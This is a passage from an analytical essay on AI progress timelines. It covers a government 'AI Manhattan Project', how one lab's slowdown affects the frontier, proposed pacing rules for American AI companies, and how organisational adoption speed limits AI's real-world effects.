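A government might instead want to go faster. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Epoch AI considered a national project that took the same share of the American economy as Apollo did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. It estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could carry out a training run with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, about two years ahead of the trend.

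Those two years apply only to the size of the training run. If half of AI's progress comes from more computing and half from better algorithms, a two-year lead in computing gives one year of progress in what the model can do. Using some of the chips for experiments would also speed up progress on algorithms, so the gain might be between one and two years. SlowCorp suggests the gain could be smaller, because a project that buys chips much faster than it can find good researchers would use many of the chips badly.

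The project would also have to be much larger than what companies are doing anyway. OpenAI's spending on computing for 2026 alone is about a fifth of the imagined budget. Data centers also take so long to build that nobody starting now could be confident of finishing by Epoch AI's date.

Most of the gain in this two-year estimate comes from money. A government could also share one company's discoveries with the others and stop them from repeating the same experiments. This might save a lot of time, but the estimate doesn't measure it.

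### One company or all of them

The world gets a new ability when the first company develops it. Suppose one company would get there on 1 June and its closest rival on 1 July. If the first company slips by six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the world waits only 30 days longer. If both slip by six weeks, the world waits the full six weeks. If a third company was also due on 1 June, the first company's slip would not delay the ability at all.

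One company's delay can still slow its rivals a little. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American companies would give Chinese companies weaker models to copy and fewer discoveries to steal. Other companies may also slow down for their own reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

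Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but not want to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes rules for all American companies. One option would require them to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

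The choice of rule matters as well as how many companies follow it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help less than other limits, partly because companies could game the measure and partly because progress outside pretraining would continue, as Pachocki recognised. That continued progress is also why Anthropic's six weeks count for so little in their model.

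Lifland doubts that even a year would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's longer plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Delays this long depend on whether governments can reach and enforce an agreement, rather than on management choices.

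### From ability to wide use

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look at a different date, when AI's effects arrive. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

This conflicts less directly with the AI Futures Project's forecasts than it may seem. Lifland estimates how much later AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work, not how much later employers will hand that work over to it.

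Suppose that hospitals need six years to change their records, rules and training before they can rely on AI. If they start in 2026 and capable AI arrives in 2028, they will be ready in 2032, even if the AI arrives two months late. If they wait for the AI before starting, they will be ready in 2034, and each month of delay in the laboratory will delay them by a month. In either case, cutting the six years by a quarter would bring wide use forward by 18 months, more than the estimated effect of any limit on the laboratories short of an international agreement.

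Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that AI might add less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030, or raise growth to 15 percent a year. In the second case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument gives a reason to doubt that share, even if AI becomes capable of the work, because so many employers would have to reorganise within four years.

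Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. A laboratory that builds a better model can use it the same day, with no outside customer to persuade, which is why Amodei aims his waiting period at this use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and those on open-ended tasks. Choosing what to research is an open-ended task. If AI stays much worse at it than at coding, laboratories will depend on human researchers, and on the managers who choose their projects, for longer than the AI Futures Project expects.
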